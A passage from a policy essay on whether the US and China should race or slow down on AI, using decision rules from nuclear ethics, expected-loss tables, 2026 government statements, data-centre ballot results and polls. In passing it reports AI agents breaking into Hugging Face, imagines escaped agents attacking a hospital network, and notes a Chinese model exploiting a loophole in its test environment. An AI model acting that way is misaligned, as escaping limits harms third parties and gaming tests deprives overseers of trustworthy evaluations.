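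Kavka's principle favours racing in the first row of the table, where the chance of at least one disaster is about 20% with racing and 27% with slowing. In the second row it favours slowing, by less than a percentage point. The result also depends on what counts as a disaster. If a rival's lead is only a setback unless it turns into domination, and only one lead in ten does, the chance of disaster in the first row is about 7.4% with racing and 5.4% with slowing, so the principle favours slowing.

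McMahan objected that applying the principle takes more knowledge than it seems to. Finding the option with the lower total risk means comparing sums of probabilities, and knowing which single event is more likely isn't always enough. He preferred a rule that gives more weight to the severity of each outcome. It favours the policy that reduces the chance of the much worse outcome, provided the chance of the less bad one does not rise by significantly more. For someone who thinks collapse is much worse than a rival lead, this rule favours slowing in the second row, where slowing cuts the risk of collapse by 3 points and raises the risk of a rival lead by 2. It doesn't settle the first row, where slowing raises the risk of a rival lead by 10 points.

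Both rules still require judging what a lead is worth and how much of it would be lost through restraint. When those judgements are poorly supported, the case is stronger for policies that a government can reverse. A company can restart a paused training run, but a country that loses functioning courts or its lead in chips may not regain them for decades.

### More options than racing or stopping

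The choice between racing and stopping leaves out most of what a government could do. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar complaint about nuclear strategy in *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT*. Theorists argued over two packages, each combining a view about which weapons to buy with a view about how to use them. Lewis proposed taking the better half of each. McMahan argued that disarmament was better than the existing policy, but noted that a third option might be better than both, such as an arsenal just large enough to deter a nuclear attack.

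AI policy can be split in the same way, because the speed of research and the treatment of people who lose from it are separate decisions. The next table compares five policies, counting collapse as a loss of 100 and a rival lead as a loss of 50. It assumes that support for displaced workers cuts the risk of collapse by two points but, because it costs money, raises the rival's chance of taking the lead by one point.

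| Policy | Chance of collapse | Chance of rival lead | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 6% | 15% | 13.5 |
| Slow down for longer than the lead allows | 3% | 25% | 15.5 |
| Slow down within the lead | 4% | 17% | 12.5 |
| Race and support the losers | 4% | 16% | 12.0 |
| Slow down within the lead and support the losers | 2% | 18% | 11.0 |

With these inputs, racing without support is better than a long slowdown but worse than the other three policies. It is the best of the five only if a rival lead is more than twice as bad as collapse. Different inputs would change the order, and a government might not manage to end a slowdown on time or pay for support that works. Even so, showing that racing is better than stopping is not enough to show that a country should race.

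Supporting people who lose out is the easiest of these to combine with the claim that a rival state could get there first. Amodei, who wants chip controls to preserve America's lead, also lists economic and tax policy among the areas governments need to rethink because of AI.

### The same sum in Beijing

McMahan noted that his argument applied to the Soviet Union as well as to the United States, and the break-even rule likewise applies to China. For a Chinese official, R would be American dominance and C would be the loss of order in China. China is behind, so it might gain less from racing. If racing lowered the chance of an American lead from 90% to 85% and raised the risk of collapse in China by three points, it would be worthwhile only if American dominance were more than 0.6 times as bad as collapse. An official who remembers what industrial powers did to China in the nineteenth century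 could easily think it is.

Each country's calculation also depends on what the other does. The American threshold of 0.3 assumes that China does not react. If China raced in response, American racing might cut the chance of a Chinese lead only from 25% to 22%, and the threshold would then be 1. Both countries would have taken on extra risk of collapse, and neither would have gained much. Greater fear on both sides would also make it harder for them to take safety precautions.

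A supporter of the rival-first claim can answer that the two governments differ. America has competitive elections and independent courts, and an outsider who values these can prefer an American lead without contradiction. This is a fair answer to anyone who says the symmetry makes the two sides morally equal. But it depends on America keeping those institutions while it races, and it won't persuade officials in Beijing, who will act on their own preferences.

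Some Chinese priorities might make Beijing more cautious than Washington. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* argues that a party obsessed with holding power would see a superintelligence as a threat to its rule and might stop one sooner than American politicians would. But it also brings up Chernobyl, and local officials who hide a fault because nobody wants to be the one to report it.

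Reassurance from Washington could persuade China not to race by making an American lead look less dangerous. But if China then held back whatever America did, American racing would again cut China's chance of getting there first by the full 10 points. The American threshold would return to 0.3, and Washington would have more reason to race than before. Each government therefore needs reason to believe that the other's restraint depends on its own.

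## What are governments and voters choosing?

By late 2026, neither the United States nor China had given the other much reason to expect restraint. Both governments said people must keep control of AI, but they kept advancing it. American voters were more cautious than their leaders, although many also wanted the country to stay ahead of China.

### Washington refuses to slow down

Republican leaders quickly rejected Amodei's September call for a slower pace of AI development, arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI would lose the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. Both statements come from Reuters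 reports quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, so Johnson's objection applies to him only if a slower pace would also lose the lead.

President Trump has sounded less certain than Johnson. When he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November he said he did not mind guardrails but feared "a deep second position". On 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said that America opposed any global regulation that might restrain AI, but acknowledged that the technology had some bad elements and needed careful handling,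 as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports. Whether guardrails would put America in second place depends on how much they slow it down, and Scott Alexander's estimate of the cost of current state laws implies a delay of only a few days.

The administration's main safety measure is voluntary. In late September Trump and about twenty senior technology executives agreed that independent parties would evaluate AI models and that companies would meet regularly to set best practices. The agreement included no binding federal rules, according to the Egyptian news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (El Balad). A company that skipped an evaluation would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty, and in a close race it would have a strong reason to do so.

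The terms El Balad describes don't help people who lose their jobs. Most displaced workers would have to rely on unemployment insurance, which in most states lasts up to 26 weeks and usually replaces less than half of a worker's pay. The record with an earlier shock is discouraging. Huang (2026) notes in *The China Shock in the AI Era* that a surge of Chinese imports in the early 2000s eliminated more than two million jobs in some American regions. The federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports stopped accepting new groups in July 2022, and it never covered jobs lost to machines.

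The strongest federal measure of the autumn restricted China rather than American laboratories. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could rent them. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. But Trump may not keep this policy for long. He told Fox News that week that America could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

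### Beijing fears disorder and hurries anyway

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September that ranked threats to social stability first among the dangers of AI. He worried about deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" (attempts to shape what a whole population believes). He ranked cyberthreats second and did not mention human extinction, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). His ministry is responsible for counter-espionage and political security, so other parts of the government may rank the dangers differently.

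In its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September, the government also warned that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" and that people should watch for the possibility that it could exceed human control. Thorbecke notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the framework also appeared in English, clearly for Western readers. The framework is a policy document, which carries less force than a law.

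Beijing nevertheless dismissed the American calls to slow down. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said on 14 September that fear-mongering and vicious competition would only hinder good global governance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi quotes in Global Times, said that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." Global Times tends to choose experts who agree with the government. But Amodei did combine his proposal with tighter limits on China's chips, so Ma had some grounds for treating his disagreement with Johnson as one about how best to stay ahead.

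Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, gave a different reason to carry on. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worried Americans, and said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to do so. Some of those risks have probably already reached China. Thorbecke reports that a paper co-written by the head of DeepSeek calls the behaviour of AI agents potentially "untrustworthy". An American security firm says the Chinese model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its closed test environment.

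Chen's list helps to explain why a government so afraid of unrest wants AI in every industry. The dangers he put first come from people using AI to spread messages, and the Chinese state has strong tools against that. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with regulators before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, and they must label AI-generated material. A factory can use AI to inspect car parts without weakening any of these controls. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of rulers and new technology, a ruler who feels fully secure allows the technology, and China's leaders may believe they are almost that secure.

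Chinese officials also have reasons to fear adopting AI too slowly. China's working-age population is shrinking, and the Communist Party relies on rising living standards for much of its support. If AI raises output per worker, the government can keep the economy growing and pay for the army and the police. China's nineteenth-century defeats give officials another reason, because they can link technological weakness with disorder.

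Job losses are the weak point of this strategy. Huang reports that unemployment among urban Chinese aged 16 to 24 reached a record 18.9% in August 2025. The national minimum for a basic pension is 143 yuan a month, or about $20, and households pay roughly a third of health costs themselves. He argues that Beijing has subsidised production when it could have strengthened this safety net. The Chinese court rulings described earlier make it harder for firms to replace workers with AI, but they can't protect graduates who haven't been hired. In effect, the government is betting that the economy will grow before people become angry, and that censorship and policing will contain the anger if growth comes too late.

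### What Trump and Xi have agreed

At their September meeting in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The White House did not say which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

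Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese hospital network, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect a deliberate attack. A quick, honest call from Washington could stop them from retaliating, though it would come only after something had gone wrong and would work only if someone in Beijing answered. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese spy balloon.

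In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". These exchanges could reduce accidents in both countries without either giving up its lead, and would give their specialists a reason to keep talking. He also said the two governments' interests would not always coincide.

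The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Chinese account said the two sides would draw up an action plan for stable relations and cooperate more on AI. In a CNBC interview the next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

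The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two versions don't contradict each other, but only Bessent's would limit what an army could do. Neither defines a major military action. Joe Biden and Xi already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that promise to other weapons.

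It would also be very hard to verify, because a satellite photo of a data centre can't show whether an officer thought about a computer's recommendation before approving it.

| Measure | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| American chip rule of 16 November | Yes. Exporters who ship without a required licence break American law. |
| September accord with AI companies | No. The companies' commitments are voluntary. |
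| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Not in itself. Regulators can turn its advice into rules, and China already has binding rules for public chatbots. |
| US–China incident channel | No known penalty for staying silent, and no public definition of an incident. |
| Human involvement in military decisions | A political understanding, known in detail only from Bessent's account. |

The governments have therefore made the weakest commitments on matters that require them to trust each other. The chip rule is also a test of the new dialogue. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to America was due to expire later in November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

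### The votes on data centres

American voters had a more direct say over the data centres that run AI. On 3 November, people in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about them and chose new limits or requirements in 40 cases, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where people voted against requiring public hearings before the city approves large industrial projects. Some newspapers gave slightly different totals because they counted before all the results were in.

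Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that about 77% of all those voting opposed data-centre development, although technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by roughly 100 to 1. The spending estimate comes from a group that campaigns against data centres. Ohio alone had 20 measures, and more than three-quarters of voters in the cities of Urbana and Hubbard supported outright bans. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that Ohio also elected Sherrod Brown to the Senate after he made opposition to data centres central to his campaign.

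Many of the data-centre measures that voters approved in 10 states are narrower than headlines about a ban suggested. They apply only to projects above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days, according to National Law Review. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Some measures are much stricter. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one in Kansas imposes a 10-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. It also reports that Arkansas and North Dakota were to hold further votes on 1 and 15 December.

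These were votes on data centres, not on whether to race China. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, attributes the results to worries about electricity bills, local control and land. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, so they came from places that already had an organised opposition. But dislike of data centres extends beyond those places. In an August survey by the energy news site Heatmap, 75% of people opposed building them in their own communities.

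Local limits on data centres have probably had little effect on America's lead so far. A 25-megawatt cap excludes sites for training frontier models, which need hundreds of megawatts, but a developer can build in another of the country's more than 19,000 towns and cities. If hundreds of places adopted similar limits, American companies would struggle to add computing power, and the country would lose some of its lead without making any model safer. Governments could reduce that risk by making data-centre owners pay for the power lines and generating capacity they need, since many voters object to electricity bills and not to AI itself.

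### What people say when pollsters mention China

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 possible harms from AI. Both groups thought civilisational collapse less likely than economic or ethical harms but more damaging. When asked whether to pause, slow, maintain or accelerate progress in response to the risks from advanced AI, voters preferred a slower pace than researchers did. More than half of each group wanted treaties and international organisations to manage the risks, the kind of arrangement Trump ruled out in Shenzhen.

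The researchers' answers deserve some caution, because only 120 of the 8,000 invited agreed to take part. The larger limitation of the voters' answers is that the question on pace did not mention China or any other possible drawback of slowing down.

Most Americans said in two 2026 polls that AI was moving too fast. In February, 63% said it was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In September, 64% said "too fast" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The two polls don't show whether the July attack on Hugging Face changed opinion, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose an answer.

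Americans also care more about the dangers at home than about the rivalry. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in the September poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and as many said the same about keeping AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). But people could call every goal important, so the answers don't show which goals they would sacrifice for others.

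Pew also asked 3,488 adults in June how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat and 22% not too or not at all. Republicans cared more than Democrats (54% against 34%), and people over 65 more than those under 30 (56% against 26%). The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that the parties differed little in their concern about AI, so they seem to agree more about its dangers than about the risk of losing to a rival.

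Many people also misjudge who is ahead. Only 12% thought the United States was more advanced in AI, while 36% thought China was. Most expert estimates put the United States ahead by several months. Someone who believes China is already winning won't think the United States has a lead that it could use to slow down, and might support racing because of that mistake.

Four polls address the choice more directly. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News survey of registered voters from December 2025. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16–18 September 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the main results of a Politico poll that appeared the same week. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) followed two weeks later, and El Balad reports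 some further results from that poll. The table paraphrases the questions.

| Sponsor | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | A careful approach to manage risks to the country, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Quinnipiac | Whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
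| Quinnipiac | Whether safety should come before staying ahead in the innovation race | 81% put safety first |
| CBS News/YouGov | What to do about the pace of AI, and whether America must develop it faster than China | Most would slow down and very few would stop, but most also say America must be faster |
| Politico | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split, although 63% see a real possibility of that outcome |

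The wording of the questions explains much of the difference. A person can choose "careful" in the Fox News poll and still expect America to stay ahead, whereas Politico's question included the possibility of falling behind. Politico's result is the only one of these that shows divided opinion. Americans clearly support safety measures that would reduce the country's lead only slightly, but these polls provide much less evidence about support for measures that would eliminate it.

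Many people want both slower AI development and a strong position against China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. El Balad reports that 69% also thought it important to compete with China. Since 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, at least 46% of respondents must have held both views. The two are compatible, because slowing down by less than the lead over China would satisfy both.

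None of these questions, as reported, includes how many months of its lead America might lose or what China would do with a lead of its own. It would be more useful to ask people whether they would accept America's lead shrinking from seven months to four in return for longer safety tests.

Many people also doubt that AI companies or the government will handle the problem well. Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a poor basis for a voluntary accord. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*.

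### Which measures could reduce both dangers?

Income support is the easiest policy for a government to adopt alone. If American unemployment reached 10%, paying $20,000 a year to each of the 10 million or so newly unemployed would cost $200 billion, or about 3% of federal spending. The cost would be much higher if AI displaced more people or kept them out of work for decades. But the payments would not delay any AI models. They would make unrest less likely and might soften opposition to new data centres. China could do the same, and might gain even more stability per yuan because its pensions and benefits are so low.

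Protecting essential services is useful no matter which country leads in AI. Faster patching and manual backups would protect hospitals from criminals and runaway AI agents as well as from Chinese cyberattacks, though Bessent calls America's lead the best defence against those attacks. It is hard to pay for thousands of small organisations to prepare for an emergency that may never come.

Chip controls could reduce both dangers if American companies used the extra lead to test their models for longer. Washington has adopted the controls but rejected the slower pace that longer testing would require. This may reduce the chance of a Chinese lead, but it does nothing for safety or jobs at home, and it gives Beijing a reason to retaliate. Offering to relax some controls in return for inspections would make better use of them, because it would give China something to gain from restraint.

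Verified limits on the most dangerous work would help most, because each country could slow down without letting the other get ahead, but they are also the furthest from being adopted. Trump opposes global rules, Beijing suspects that calls for restraint are meant to contain it, and neither government has publicly proposed inspecting the other's data centres. The two countries could use the dialogue to prepare for such limits by agreeing on what counts as an incident and having specialists from both sides run the same safety tests. If those steps failed, neither side would have given up much.

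Other policies reduce one danger but increase the other. If the United States halted development for a long time and China did not, Americans would be protected for a while, but the United States would probably lose its lead. Leaving companies to regulate themselves, as Johnson suggests, might keep development fast but lead to more accidents. China is making the same trade by pushing rapid adoption with a thin safety net. Under the break-even rule, such policies make sense only for someone confident about which danger is worse and how much the policy would change each. Income support and stronger public services require much less confidence, because they are worth having even if the fear of China is exaggerated.
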